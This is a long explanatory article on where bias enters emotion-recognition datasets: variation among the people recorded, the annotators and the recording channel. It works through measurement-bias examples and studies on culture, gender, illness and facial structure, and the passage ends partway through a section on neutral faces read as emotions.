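# Sources of bias in emotion-recognition data: the people observed, the annotators and the recording channel

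## Emotion recognition as communication between a sender and a receiver

Affective computing is the building of computer systems that recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. The name comes from a 1995 paper by the American computer scientist Rosalind Picard, and the field draws on psychology, cognitive science and engineering. Much of its work is emotion recognition, in which a program takes a recording of a person, such as a video of a face, a stretch of speech or a trace of the pulse, and estimates what that person feels or shows. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, write that the field's tools are spreading in education, health care and the workplace, partly as automated screening that helps decide who receives counselling or an in-person interview.

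Emotion-recognition programs learn from examples. To make each example, a person feels or acts an emotion, a device records the person, and an annotator labels the emotion. Mistakes can enter at each of these steps, and a program trained on data containing them is likely to repeat them.

### How a system learns from recordings

Suppose a developer wants software that detects anger in video calls. The developer first recruits participants, often whoever is easiest to reach, and films them while they react to something or carry out a task. Software then converts each film into features, numbers that each describe one aspect of it, such as how far the eyebrows have dropped or how loud the voice is. Separately, the participants or a panel of observers label each film with an emotion. The developer merges the labels into a single value by averaging ratings or taking a majority vote. Engineers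 call this value the ground truth because they treat it as correct in both training and testing.

What remains is to fit a model. In its simplest form the model is a weighted sum:

predicted anger = β₀ + β₁ × (brow lowering) + β₂ × (loudness) + …

A learning algorithm picks the weights β that bring the predictions closest to the ground truth. Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, but the target is the same. The developer then runs the model on recordings not used in training and checks how often its predictions match the labels. Tay, Woo and colleagues caution in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias* that ground truth is just the data the model has to predict, with all the limitations of other data. A model can therefore get a high accuracy score by matching labels that are wrong.

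Many systems describe the face in action units (AUs), each of which stands for a visible muscle movement. AUs come from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. AU12 raises the corners of the lips, AU4 lowers the brow, and the textbook expression of surprise combines AU1 and AU2 (the inner and outer brow going up) with AU26 (the jaw dropping). Gratch's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* gives OpenFace and AFFDEX as examples of programs that have learned to imitate trained human coders and turn an image of a face into a list of AUs. An AU describes only movement. Labeling AU12 "happy" requires a further inference, which can be wrong even when the coding is right.

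Datasets commonly label emotions either with categories such as anger, fear and joy or on two continuous scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). On these scales, sadness is unpleasant and fairly low in arousal, while contentment is pleasant and also low in arousal. The scales capture degrees that categories miss, but they lose some distinctions, such as the one between anger and fear, which are both unpleasant and high in arousal.

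Who does the labelling also matters. A first-party label comes from the person who had the emotion, and a third-party label comes from an observer. Acted datasets fit neither description well, because the label is the instruction the actor received. Gratch mentions the product Emoreader, whose training set holds 72,800 faces from 3,092 actors, and the company Affectiva, which used trained coders to mark images for the presence or absence of disgust. Emoreader's labels have nothing to do with what the actors felt, and nobody knows what the people in Affectiva's images felt.

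*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own emotion labels (first-party) with labels from other people and from language models (third-party). The researchers asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload posts they had written in the past year and to tick, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral", everything they thought each post expressed. Six other people and five large language models then labelled each of the 729 posts, and the researchers merged the labels by majority vote, separately for people and models. If two out of three voters tick "annoyance" and the third ticks "sadness", for example, the merged label leaves out sadness. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels match only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they match completely. Agreement between the merged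 labels and the writers' own ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

That is poor agreement, but the figures come from screenshots of posts and may not apply to films of faces. The writers reported what they thought a post expressed, in some cases months later, so even these first-party labels are not a direct record of what anyone felt.

### Why an emotion has no true value to check against

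No instrument can check a program's estimate of anger the way a tape measure can check an estimate of height. Anger is what Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call an unobservable theoretical construct, like socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, using assumptions about how those things relate to it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms arise when developers treat the measure and the construct as the same thing.

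The observable signs used to infer an emotion are not consistent with one another. A widely held account divides an emotion into changes in the body, an urge to act, an expression and a feeling. According to Emotion Researcher's *Feelings, and the Multicomponential Approach to Emotions*, any single measure may therefore support only a probabilistic guess about which emotion is present. Gratch describes an emerging consensus that these components are loosely linked, so that people smile out of politeness or move their mouths because they are talking.

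Researchers who want to know what a person feels usually ask them. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* calls self-report the most direct measure of feeling and considers faces and physiology unsuitable for inferring it, but notes that people can misjudge their own bodily arousal. Some psychologists support the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that people build emotions by categorising varied sensations and that no emotion has a distinctive facial or bodily pattern. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* concludes that, if this theory is right, self-report should take priority over other measures, and its errors would matter more because nothing else could be used to check it.

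### Sender, channel and receiver

Booth and colleagues tracked these inferences using a framework borrowed from communication engineering. In Claude Shannon's 1948 model, which dealt with problems such as sending speech down a telephone line, an encoder turns information into a signal, a channel carries the signal and may add noise, and a decoder reconstructs the information. David Berlo later recast the scheme as sender, message, channel and receiver. Marc Mehu and Klaus Scherer applied it to software that interprets social behaviour, paying particular attention to how unreliable and context-dependent human signals are.

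In Booth and colleagues' version, communication begins with a source concept, which is whatever the sender has to convey. For example, a woman on a video call is angry at a colleague's remark. She forms an action plan, perhaps without thinking about it, and encodes her anger in a clipped tone and a lowered brow. The channel is everything between her and whoever interprets the recording, including the camera, the microphone and the video compression. An annotator who later watches the recording perceives some version of her behaviour, forms an internal representation of it and decodes it into an estimated concept, such as "frustrated". Communication succeeds to the extent that the estimated concept matches the source concept.

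In this model, bias can come from individual differences between senders, noise in the channel, or individual differences between receivers. Booth and colleagues illustrate these sources with a woman telling a friend about her feelings. A speech impediment may interrupt what she says, and her elderly friend may miss some words because of high-frequency hearing loss or forget part of the story. If these problems happen regularly, communication works systematically worse for people with speech impediments, hearing loss or poor memory.

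Training a model links several such exchanges. In the first, the participant is the sender and the annotator is the receiver. The annotators then become senders, and their ratings pass through a questionnaire or rating tool to whoever merges them. The participant's behaviour also reaches what Booth and colleagues call a machine observer, such as a face-tracking program, which extracts features from it. The learning algorithm receives both these features and the merged labels. Finally, developers and clients receive the model's predictions, judge whether the system is good enough, and may send everyone back to an earlier step.

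Some links matter much more than others. Modern hardware rarely corrupts a file of features when copying it between disks, and there is no reason why this would happen more to one group of people than another. A video call can affect groups differently because the quality of people's internet connections varies with their income. The two branches can also share a fault. When compression blurs out a slight frown, both the annotator and the face tracker miss it. The label and the feature then agree, so an accuracy test does not reveal the error.

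Booth and colleagues argue that a model that no longer changes after training cannot itself be a source of bias. It always turns the same features into the same prediction, so any bias in its output must have come from earlier in the chain. Tay and colleagues, a team that includes Booth, count the training of the algorithm as a separate source of bias from biased data, because training may lead a model to use or weight features differently for different groups. The two positions are close, because Booth and colleagues include the choices of the people who built the system among the earlier sources, and the training procedure is one of those choices.

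The larger objection is to treating emotion as a message at all. Schirmer, Croy and colleagues (2024), in *Non‐verbal effecting*, grant that the sender and receiver model usefully guided early research, but consider it only a partial success. People recognise emotions from non-verbal behaviour at rates above chance, though arguably not far above it under rigorous testing. In one experiment with six emotional faces and seven possible answers, accuracy ranged from 60 to 97 per cent; for touch, with twelve emotions and thirteen answers, it ranged from about 18 to 83 per cent. Schirmer and colleagues think the model falls short because no simple code links behaviour to emotion. Joy can come with laughter or with sobbing, and people smile when they are happy, proud, scheming, sad or afraid. They propose that researchers study how behaviour affects others and the person who produces it, instead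 of studying its supposed meaning. Mehu (2015), one of the two researchers whose work Booth and colleagues extended, makes a related argument in *The integration of emotional and symbolic components in multimodal communication*. He suggests that emotion is a property of signals that makes them more effective at influencing others, rather than a content that they carry.

These are good reasons to doubt the model as a theory of why people smile, but they matter less when it is used to find where training data can go wrong. Whatever a smile is for, labelling it "joy" treats it as a message whose content is joy, so it makes sense to ask what happened between the person and the label. However, if the objection is right and behaviour carries no fixed content, some mismatches between source and estimate are nobody's error, and better cameras or annotators will not remove them.

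### Contamination, deficiency and bias

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has terms for two kinds of error. Contamination is variation in a measure that is unrelated to what is being measured. If an anger detector responds to loudness, background noise that makes people raise their voices will contaminate its scores. Deficiency is variation in the emotion that the measure fails to capture, as when the same detector misses people who go quiet when they are enraged.

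Booth and colleagues call a measure biased only when systematic error affects one group differently from another. If an error raises or lowers everyone's scores in the same way, they call the measure inaccurate. Deficiency and contamination can therefore occur without bias, and a single cause can produce both. Their example is a program that judges how employable people seem from their voice and manner, and that has learned only from White people. When applied to other groups, it is deficient because it lacks the patterns that would be informative about them, and contaminated because it uses patterns learned from White people instead.

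A difference between group averages does not prove bias, though people often treat it as proof. Men are on average taller than women, so a tape measure that gave both sexes the same average height would be faulty. But a real difference and a biased measure can occur together. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, and that men do so more often and by more. Someone who used those profiles to compute the height gap between the sexes would overestimate it. Researchers can check height by measuring people in person, but they have no equivalent check for anger. A gap between two groups' average anger scores could therefore mean that the groups differ, that the measure works differently for each group, or both.

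Booth and colleagues treat fairness as separate from bias. They define it as a social judgement about whether a measure, its use and the explanations given for it are appropriate, and this judgement varies between cultures and individuals. An unbiased measure can strike people as unfair, for example when it reflects a real difference that an unjust history produced. More bias can also lead to outcomes that many would call fairer. They cite research on college admissions in which an algorithm with access to applicants' race could help admit more Black students without lowering average grades. Using race is still a bias by the psychometric definition, because race is irrelevant to what the algorithm measures.

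### A worked example with two groups

A short equation makes the distinctions easier to handle:

x = a + b·θ + e

Here θ (theta) is a person's true anger, x is the score that an annotator or a program gives, a is a fixed offset, b is a slope for how strongly the score responds to true anger, and e is random noise that averages out to zero. The equation is an illustration, not fitted to a particular emotion dataset, but its form is standard. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version for survey questions, in which the offset, the slope and the spread of the noise may each differ from group to group.

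Suppose that in both group A and group B, half the people are calm, with a true anger of 2, and half are angry, with a true anger of 8. The true average in each group is therefore 5. The measure works perfectly for group A, with a equal to 0, b equal to 1 and no noise. The table shows possible results for group B.

| Measure for group B | a | b | Score of a calm person | Score of an angry person | Group average |
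|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for group A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Shifted offset | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Flattened slope | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Shifted offset and flattened slope | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5 |

The shifted offset is contamination. Everyone in group B scores 1.5 points too high however angry they are, perhaps because annotators see naturally low brows as a scowl. The flattened slope is deficiency. A real difference of 6 points between calm and angry people shrinks to 3, and if the software raises an alarm above a score of 5, it misses every angry person in group B. In the last row, the two groups have identical averages, so comparing averages shows no bias, yet calm people in group B score 1.5 too high and angry people 1.5 too low. Leitgöb and colleagues point out that an unequal measure can hide a true difference as easily as it can create a false one. In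 their terms, comparing averages across groups requires equal slopes and equal offsets, while comparing how the construct relates to something else, such as age, requires only equal slopes.

Noise can make a measure inaccurate without making it biased. If a is 0 and b is 1 for both groups and e follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, about 16 per cent of calm people in each group will score above 5 and set off the alarm. If the standard deviation is instead 1 in group A and 3 in group B, false alarms fall to roughly one calm person in 740 in group A and stay at 16 per cent in group B, although both averages are still 5. Tay and colleagues count this as measurement bias too, since their definition covers differences in accuracy between groups as well as different scores at the same true level.

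The usual remedies and checks also work differently on the three errors. Averaging over several annotators reduces noise. With nine annotators whose errors are independent, it reduces a standard deviation of 3 to 1, but it does not reduce an offset of 1.5 that all nine share. One common check compares how well scores correlate with the ground truth in each group. It cannot detect a shared offset either, because without noise the correlation is 1 in every row of the table. It does detect unequal noise, where the correlation with true anger would be 0.95 in group A and 0.71 in group B.

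In practice nobody knows θ, so developers test their models against labels. If annotators add 1.5 points to the rating of everyone in group B and a model learns to do the same, its predictions match the labels exactly in both groups, and comparing them with the labels reveals no bias.

The result also depends on whether θ stands for the emotion people show or the emotion they feel. Suppose two groups feel equally angry but one shows it less. If a program scores visible expression correctly, the slope for displayed anger is 1 in both groups, but the slope for felt anger is flatter in the less expressive group. The scores are therefore biased only as a measure of felt anger. According to Gratch, most algorithms sold as emotion recognition are built to recognise expressions but are often marketed as revealing what people feel.

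## How people differ in showing the same emotion

In the sender and receiver model, the first step is from a feeling to the behaviour that shows it. Psychologists have studied this step for decades with much the same experiment. They try to provoke an emotion with a film clip or an event, ask participants what they felt, code how their faces moved, and count how often the expected expression appeared. For anger, that expression combines a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips.

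### How often the expected face appears

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviews research on how people express the six most studied emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The largest pool of results it discusses is a 2018 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which combined results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31.

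How often people show the predicted expression depends on how strictly it is defined. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found the complete expression in 13 per cent of cases, using only studies that had looked for it. The figure rose to 23 per cent when partial expressions were also counted. The correlation was 0.30, almost unchanged from the earlier estimate. A program that recognised only the complete textbook expression would therefore miss about seven emotional episodes in eight.

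Results outside the laboratory look similar. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips. Many psychologists took this smile for a sign of genuine happiness, but interacting with an audience predicted it better than the fighters' reported happiness did. People asked to pose an emotion come much closer to the textbook face, so that face is far more common in datasets of actors than in ordinary life.

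Some emotions show on the face more readily than others. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, on a tutoring program, reports that students' own accounts and face-reading software agreed 84 per cent of the time for happiness and 7 per cent for surprise. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported the most anger in the condition meant to make them angry and the most sadness in the one meant to make them sad, yet software found no difference between conditions in facial anger or sadness, though it did find one in joy. Software can miss a movement that a person made, so these results reflect both how people show emotion and how well the software detects it.

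A detector also needs specificity, meaning that the face seldom appears without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues could not estimate this, because most studies do not report how often people scowl when they are not angry. That rate affects how reliably a scowl indicates anger. Suppose that people are angry a tenth of the time, and scowl in 22 per cent of angry moments and 5 per cent of other moments. In 1,000 moments, the 100 angry ones would include 22 scowls and the other 900 would include 45, so only a third of scowls would come from anger. If people scowled in just 1 per cent of other moments, the share would be 71 per cent.

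### The case for a regular link

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the 2021 meta-analysis. They point out that the association it found is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and exceeds 76 per cent of the effects reported by earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies that compared the same person at different moments, and kept studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness. They argue that including both would make the effect even larger.

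The two camps are mostly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is strong evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but one then accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the other, which is a poor basis for judging one person on one occasion.

The objection about leaving out within-person studies seems to me the more important one for engineering, and the equation from the worked example, x = a + b·θ + e, shows why. Suppose every person's expression follows their own anger perfectly, with a slope b of 1 and no noise, but the offset a varies between people with a standard deviation of 9 because some faces are livelier than others. As before, people are calm (2) half the time and angry (8) the other half, so anger has a standard deviation of 3. The correlation is 1 within each person but falls to 3/√(3² + 9²), or about 0.32, across a crowd in which everyone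 supplies one recording. Real expressions are noisy too, but a low correlation across people does not prove that the link within each person is weak.

*Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* reports a within-person correlation among tennis players of 0.58 between positive feelings and positive expressions after won points, and 0.64 between negative feelings and negative expressions after lost points. Players rated their own expressions, which might inflate these figures. However, the link held when an expression counted only if two outside coders both saw it. After a won point, each extra unit of felt intensity multiplied the odds of such an expression by 1.95.

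The largest studies in favour of a regular link between emotions and facial expressions come from Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and their collaborators. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) used neural networks to find 16 types of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type went with particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and these associations were 70 per cent the same across 12 world regions. The study links expressions to contexts rather than to emotions, because nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

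In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), participants watched short clips from a set of 2,185, filmed themselves on their webcams and reported their feelings, which gave 45,231 recordings. The researchers then tried to predict the average feeling that each clip evoked from the faces of the people watching it. When they used one viewer's face per clip, the predictions correlated with the average feeling at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When they averaged the faces of many viewers, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80, because averaging cancels out individual differences and leaves what the viewers share.

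This is the best reply to the sceptics, but it shows only that expressions follow feelings in a regular way when pooled across many people, and a program that screens a job applicant has a single face to go on. Even with pooled faces, only 12 of the 21 kinds of feeling that participants reported could be told apart, and sadness and anger fell into the same kind. Several of the team, including Cowen, work at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition software. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), from Northeastern Global News at the university where Barrett works, reported in November that machine learning had not settled the dispute.

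### Culture and display rules

Psychologists attribute part of the variation to display rules, the norms people learn about which emotions to show, to whom and where. *Tears of Joy as an Emotional Expression of the Meaning of Life* describes Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen's classic demonstration, in which American and Japanese participants watched a film with a stranger present. Unlike the Americans, the Japanese participants tended to cover negative emotions with smiles.

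Later surveys found such norms in many places. *Emotion displays in media* cites a meta-analysis of 190 studies from 29 countries, in which people in more individualist countries more strongly endorsed showing emotion. Norms also vary within a country. In *The Expression Regulation Scale (ERS)*, Monaghan, Shou and colleagues (2025) asked a representative British sample about 64 emotions in public and in private, with close and with distant others. However, endorsing a norm in a questionnaire does not show that a person's facial expressions follow it.

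The webcam project is more useful for measuring the size of the effect on faces. Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American viewers to predict feelings from expressions, then applied it to Japanese viewers. The correlation between its predictions and what the Japanese viewers reported was only 0.01. They then standardised the expressions within each country by subtracting the country's average for each type of expression and dividing by its standard deviation. This raised the correlation to 0.67. When the model was trained on Japanese viewers and applied to Americans, standardising raised the correlation only from 0.54 to 0.61.

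Japanese viewers muted some expressions more than others. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60 per cent more pronounced in North America and Europe, while a few others were slightly stronger in Japan. A model that had learned how much weight to give each expression in one country therefore had the wrong weights for the other. If the muting had been uniform, the collapse in correlation would be hard to explain, because correlation does not depend on scale.

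The Japanese sample had only 61 people, compared with 1,332 who took the survey in English, so a few individuals could sway the result. Participants were also told to use their faces expressively, because people in a pilot had said they held their reactions back. This probably weakened the effect of the display rules, so the gap may be wider in ordinary life.

A reduced expression needs a different correction from one that uses different muscles. If someone smiles half as widely for the same joy, the measure is deficient, but rescaling can recover much of the signal because its form is unchanged, unless the movement is too small for the camera to detect. If someone expresses the emotion with other muscles, the measure is both deficient and contaminated, and rescaling doesn't help. *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana* cites a finding that people in Quebec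 and Gabon posed fear, embarrassment and disgust similarly but used different muscles for serenity, shame and contempt. Such "dialects" are one reason annotators tend to read expressions from their own culture better.

### Gender and age

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, filmed 148 Korean adults, about half of them women, while they watched clips meant to evoke joy, anxiety or sadness. Software scored their faces, and the participants rated their own feelings. During the joyful clips, the women showed more positive expression than the men, a moderate difference (r of about 0.31, calculated from the test statistic). The women's ratings of joy fell just short of being significantly higher than the men's (p = 0.06), so a small difference in feeling may account for some of the difference in expression.

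The other clips did not show this pattern. Women both reported and showed more anxiety than men, which suggests a difference in the emotion itself. They reported more sadness but did not show more. Across all participants, the correlation between facial expression and self-rating was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and indistinguishable from zero for sadness. Correcting every score for women by one fixed amount would therefore give wrong results for at least one of these emotions.

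Evidence on how age affects facial expression is mixed. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* lists nine earlier studies that found no difference between younger and older adults in producing facial expressions, seven that found weaker expressions in older adults and four that found stronger ones, with one study counted on both sides. It also cites a review that concluded that spontaneous expression does not change with age. The link between feeling and facial expression may still be looser in later life, as the paper's title indicates, but these findings don't justify assuming that an older person's face shows less.

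Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, write that ageing brings wrinkles, reduced muscle tone and smaller eyebrow movements, which can make surprise or anger harder for software to detect. They add that children's expressions may be less distinct than adults' and may not match what the children feel. Facial muscles also differ in size and arrangement from person to person, and some people lack certain muscles, according to Barrett and colleagues.

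### Illness, disability and autism

Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga also survey the conditions that change how people express emotion. They give the direction of each effect but not its size, so their survey shows where a system could fail without establishing how often it does.

People with depression or schizophrenia often show fewer expressions, which is called flattened affect, but their feelings are not always weaker. A low score understates the feeling if it is intact, as with the flattened slope in the worked example, but is correct if the feeling has faded too. The recording looks the same in both cases, and the main way to tell them apart is the person's own account. People with post-traumatic stress disorder may show blunted or exaggerated responses, so a developer cannot tell from a diagnosis alone which way to adjust.

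Parkinson's disease slows and stiffens the facial muscles and flattens prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. Because these effects occur together, adding a microphone to a camera may improve emotion recognition less than a developer hopes. The disease also affects mood, so a still face or a flat voice does not prove that the person feels fine.

Facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles that often affects one side, changes the shape of an expression as well as its intensity. If only half of the mouth rises in a smile, the movement will be rare or absent in the data of a model trained on symmetrical smiles. Rescaling the movement of the whole face would not restore the missing half. The person may still convey joy clearly through voice, posture and words, but a program that analyses only faces does not use these cues.

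The effect of autism on expression is harder to summarize. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga write that people who are not neurotypical may have difficulty expressing emotions. This describes reduced expression, or at least expression that others find hard to read. But autistic people's expressions range from very still to very animated, so an average describes few of them. Whether "difficulty" is the right word also depends on the standard of comparison. A movement that is unusual among the people in the training data may be consistent for the person who makes it, in which case a model could learn it from that person's own recordings.

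### Sweat, pulse and medicines

Bodily signals vary at least as much, even though people have little control over their sweat glands. Barrett and colleagues report that in anger, skin conductance can go up, go down or stay the same, and that it also rises in many other emotional states. Individual studies find bodily patterns that separate one emotion from another, but the patterns change from study to study, even when researchers use the same methods and draw on the same population. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the body's response depends on the situation or the sensors are too crude to detect a consistent pattern.

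Measures of emotion also agree only modestly with one another. In the MetaTutor research, skin conductance agreed with facial expression 60 per cent of the time and with students' own reports 41 per cent of the time.

A loud noise or a mild shock produces a clear peak in most people's skin conductance but barely changes it in others, whom psychophysiologists call non-responders. A non-responder may be as startled or upset as anyone, so reading the flat trace as calm is a case of deficiency, because the measure can miss an emotion that is present. Developers have no good way to handle these recordings. If they discard them as faulty, the dataset leaves out a group of people on whom the finished product will be used. If they rescale each trace to the person's own range, a common way to make people comparable, they make tiny fluctuations look like strong reactions.

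Medicines can also change how emotion shows in the body. Some antidepressants and treatments for an overactive bladder can reduce sweating because they block acetylcholine, the chemical messenger that activates sweat glands. Beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and heart conditions, slow the pulse and limit how much it rises under stress. Some antipsychotic drugs cause stiffness like that of Parkinson's disease, so a still face in someone with schizophrenia may come partly from the treatment. Older and ill people take more medicines, so these effects can bias measurements against them even when a drug acts the same way in everyone.

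### Why classifiers miss more of men's emotions

People also differ in how they put emotions into writing. The largest test of this used TalkLife, a social media platform where users share their feelings and attach a mood tag to each post, which serves as a first-party label. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) compared these tags with the output of programs that detect emotion or sentiment in text.

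The researchers registered their plan in advance, with two competing predictions. Programs might make more errors on women's posts, because machine learning often works worse for groups underrepresented in the training data, or on men's posts, because women tend to be more expressive and men report more trouble describing their feelings. The team selected 16 of the platform's 64 mood tags and analysed 1,711,514 English posts by 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female.

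Since the programs use different labels, the researchers reduced every answer to positive, negative or neutral. They then counted two kinds of error. In a valence error, the program gets the direction wrong, for example by labelling an angry post positive. In a salience error, it labels the post neutral. Each rate is the share of answers with that error, leaving out answers with the other error. If a program labels a third of angry posts positive, a third neutral and a third negative, both rates are 50 per cent, and the total error is 67 per cent.

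Valence errors from the dictionary methods, which look up words in a list, and the trained classifiers were significantly higher for men in all 18 comparisons by sentiment, 43 of 45 by emotion and 115 of 144 by mood tag. They were not significantly higher for women in any comparison. Nine large language models also made more errors on men's posts, but the team had not included these models in the registered plan. To protect users' privacy, it ran only models small enough for its own computers, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

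To show what the gap could do to research, Smirnov and colleagues imagined two groups that express an emotion equally often. If a program misses a share e of women's posts and e + Δ of men's, an all-female group will seem to express the emotion more often than an all-male group by

k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

For example, if the program misses 30 per cent of women's posts and 37 per cent of men's, k is 0.7/0.63 − 1, or 11 per cent. In the data, k exceeded 10 per cent for 48 per cent of the combinations of program and mood tag, and reached a maximum of about 50 per cent. Smirnov and colleagues warn that apparent shifts in public emotion could result solely from a change in how many men and women are posting.

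That warning is right in principle, but k compares an all-female group with an all-male one. With the same error rates, a platform whose users went from 50 to 60 per cent women would show a false rise of about 1 per cent. For comparison, the researchers cite a 40 per cent rise in sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The bias matters a great deal in comparisons of men with women, but much less in a mixed population whose make-up changes slowly.

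#### Less explicit writing or lower expectations

Because the result was so consistent across very different programs, the team suspected the human labels that many of them learn from. They examined enISEAR, a collection of 1,001 event descriptions, each written by a person of known gender to match a given emotion. One writer, for instance, recalled feeling disgust on reading that hunters had killed a famous lion. The collection's creators removed the emotion word from each description and asked five annotators to pick the emotion from a list of seven. Of the 5,005 labels, about 27.8 per cent were wrong for men's descriptions and 23.6 per cent for women's.

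The difference deserves attention, but it is less certain than its p-value of 0.001 suggests. The test assumes that the 5,005 labels are independent, but each sentence has five labels, so one obscure sentence can produce five errors. With one majority label per sentence, the error rates were 23.4 and 18.2 per cent, and the p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The evidence favours the view that men wrote less explicitly over the view that readers expected less emotion from them. The annotators did not know who had written a sentence, and the programs did not know who had written a post, so a reader could hold men to a different standard only by guessing that the writer was a man. Dictionary methods look up words without guessing the writer's gender, so their errors on men's posts suggest that men used fewer of the listed words or used them differently.

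Gender norms could lead people to write this way. According to *Are you really smiling?*, a study of display rules for emojis, people expect men to restrain their emotions more than women do, but consider anger more appropriate in men, and sadness and happiness more appropriate in women. Smirnov and colleagues found the smallest average gaps for posts tagged annoyed, frustrated and angry (4 to 5 per cent) and large ones for excited (24 per cent) and lonely (16 per cent), which roughly fits those norms. Posts tagged furious do not fit the pattern, with a gap of 17 per cent.

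Receivers may also be at fault. People chose the words in each dictionary and labelled the texts used to train the classifiers. If they were more familiar with how women tend to write about feelings than with how men do, the tools would work worse for men even if nobody knew a writer's gender. Men may also use the tags differently, for example by tagging a joke "furious", in which case the program's answer could be closer to the truth than the tag. Smirnov and colleagues leave the cause open. An experiment could separate the explanations by showing readers the same posts under male and female names, and by having writers of both genders describe the same events. Until someone runs it, less explicit writing by men is the more likely main cause, which would be a deficiency at the sender.

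### Fitting a model to one person

Developers can account for differences in how people show emotion by adapting models to individuals or groups. *A Survey on Personalized Affective Computing in Human-Machine Interaction* (Li, Waleed and Salam, 2023) describes several ways to do this. The most personalised approach trains a separate model for each user on only that user's recordings. One such system evolved a classifier for each person that recognised emotions from that person's facial action units. A group-specific model instead learns from people who share a trait, such as gender, and the survey cites several studies in which gender-specific classifiers were more accurate than general ones. A compromise is to train a general model on many people and then fine-tune it with a small amount of data from the user.

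The gain should be largest where people differ in a stable way. A personal model can learn that a particular man's slight frown means fury, or that a woman with facial palsy smiles with one side of her mouth. It removes the differences in offset that pulled the correlation down to 0.32 in the example above. The webcam data suggest that individual differences matter more than cultural ones. Faces could explain part of the variation in reported feelings, and Cowen and colleagues attribute 70 per cent of that part to experiences particular to the individual and the rest to what viewers shared within or across countries. The 70 per cent overstates what a personal model could correct, because some of it reflects different feelings about the same clip rather than different ways of showing the same feeling.

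Personal models need a lot of data from each user. The user has to supply labelled recordings, ideally over weeks and in several moods, and until then the system has little data to work with. Rare emotions are especially difficult because someone who is seldom furious provides few examples of fury. Users usually supply the labels themselves, so the labels contain the errors of self-report. The developer also ends up holding an intimate record of each user's emotional life. Li, Waleed and Salam consider one-person models suitable when there are few users and each will use the system for a long time. By that standard, the models suit a device that someone wears for years far better than a 20-minute job interview.

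Many systems use a simple correction for individual differences. They subtract each user's average score, so that only departures from the person's normal state count. This stops a naturally low brow from counting as a scowl, but it also makes people difficult to compare. If one person is angry half the time and another almost always, the second person's anger sits near zero after the subtraction, and the program treats it as calm. The correction can also hide months of depression if the user was already depressed when the system recorded the baseline.

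## Faces and voices that are mistaken for emotions

A program that analyses a stranger has only one picture or recording, so it cannot subtract the person's average score to separate lasting traits from a passing expression. In the equation x = a + b·θ + e, a trait that resembles an emotion raises the offset a for everyone who has it, whatever they feel.

### Neutral faces that resemble expressions

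People as well as programs mistake the structure of a face for emotion. *The Expressive Triad* (Albohn and Adams, 2021) describes experiments in which researchers altered expressionless faces. People saw anger and dominance in faces with lower eyebrows, and fear and submissiveness in faces with higher ones. A shorter distance between the eyes and the mouth made a face look angry, and a longer one made it look sad. Expressions change these distances briefly, but the distances also differ permanently from person to person.

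Albohn and Adams then trained models on several thousand faces with various expressions. One model used the shape of the face, another its colour and a third its texture. A weighted combination of the three recognised the emotion in nearly 90 per cent of new faces. On photographs of 93 White men and 90 White women with neutral expressions, the combination gave the men higher scores for anger and the women higher scores for fear. It also gave the men slightly higher scores for happiness, although the shape model alone scored the women higher.

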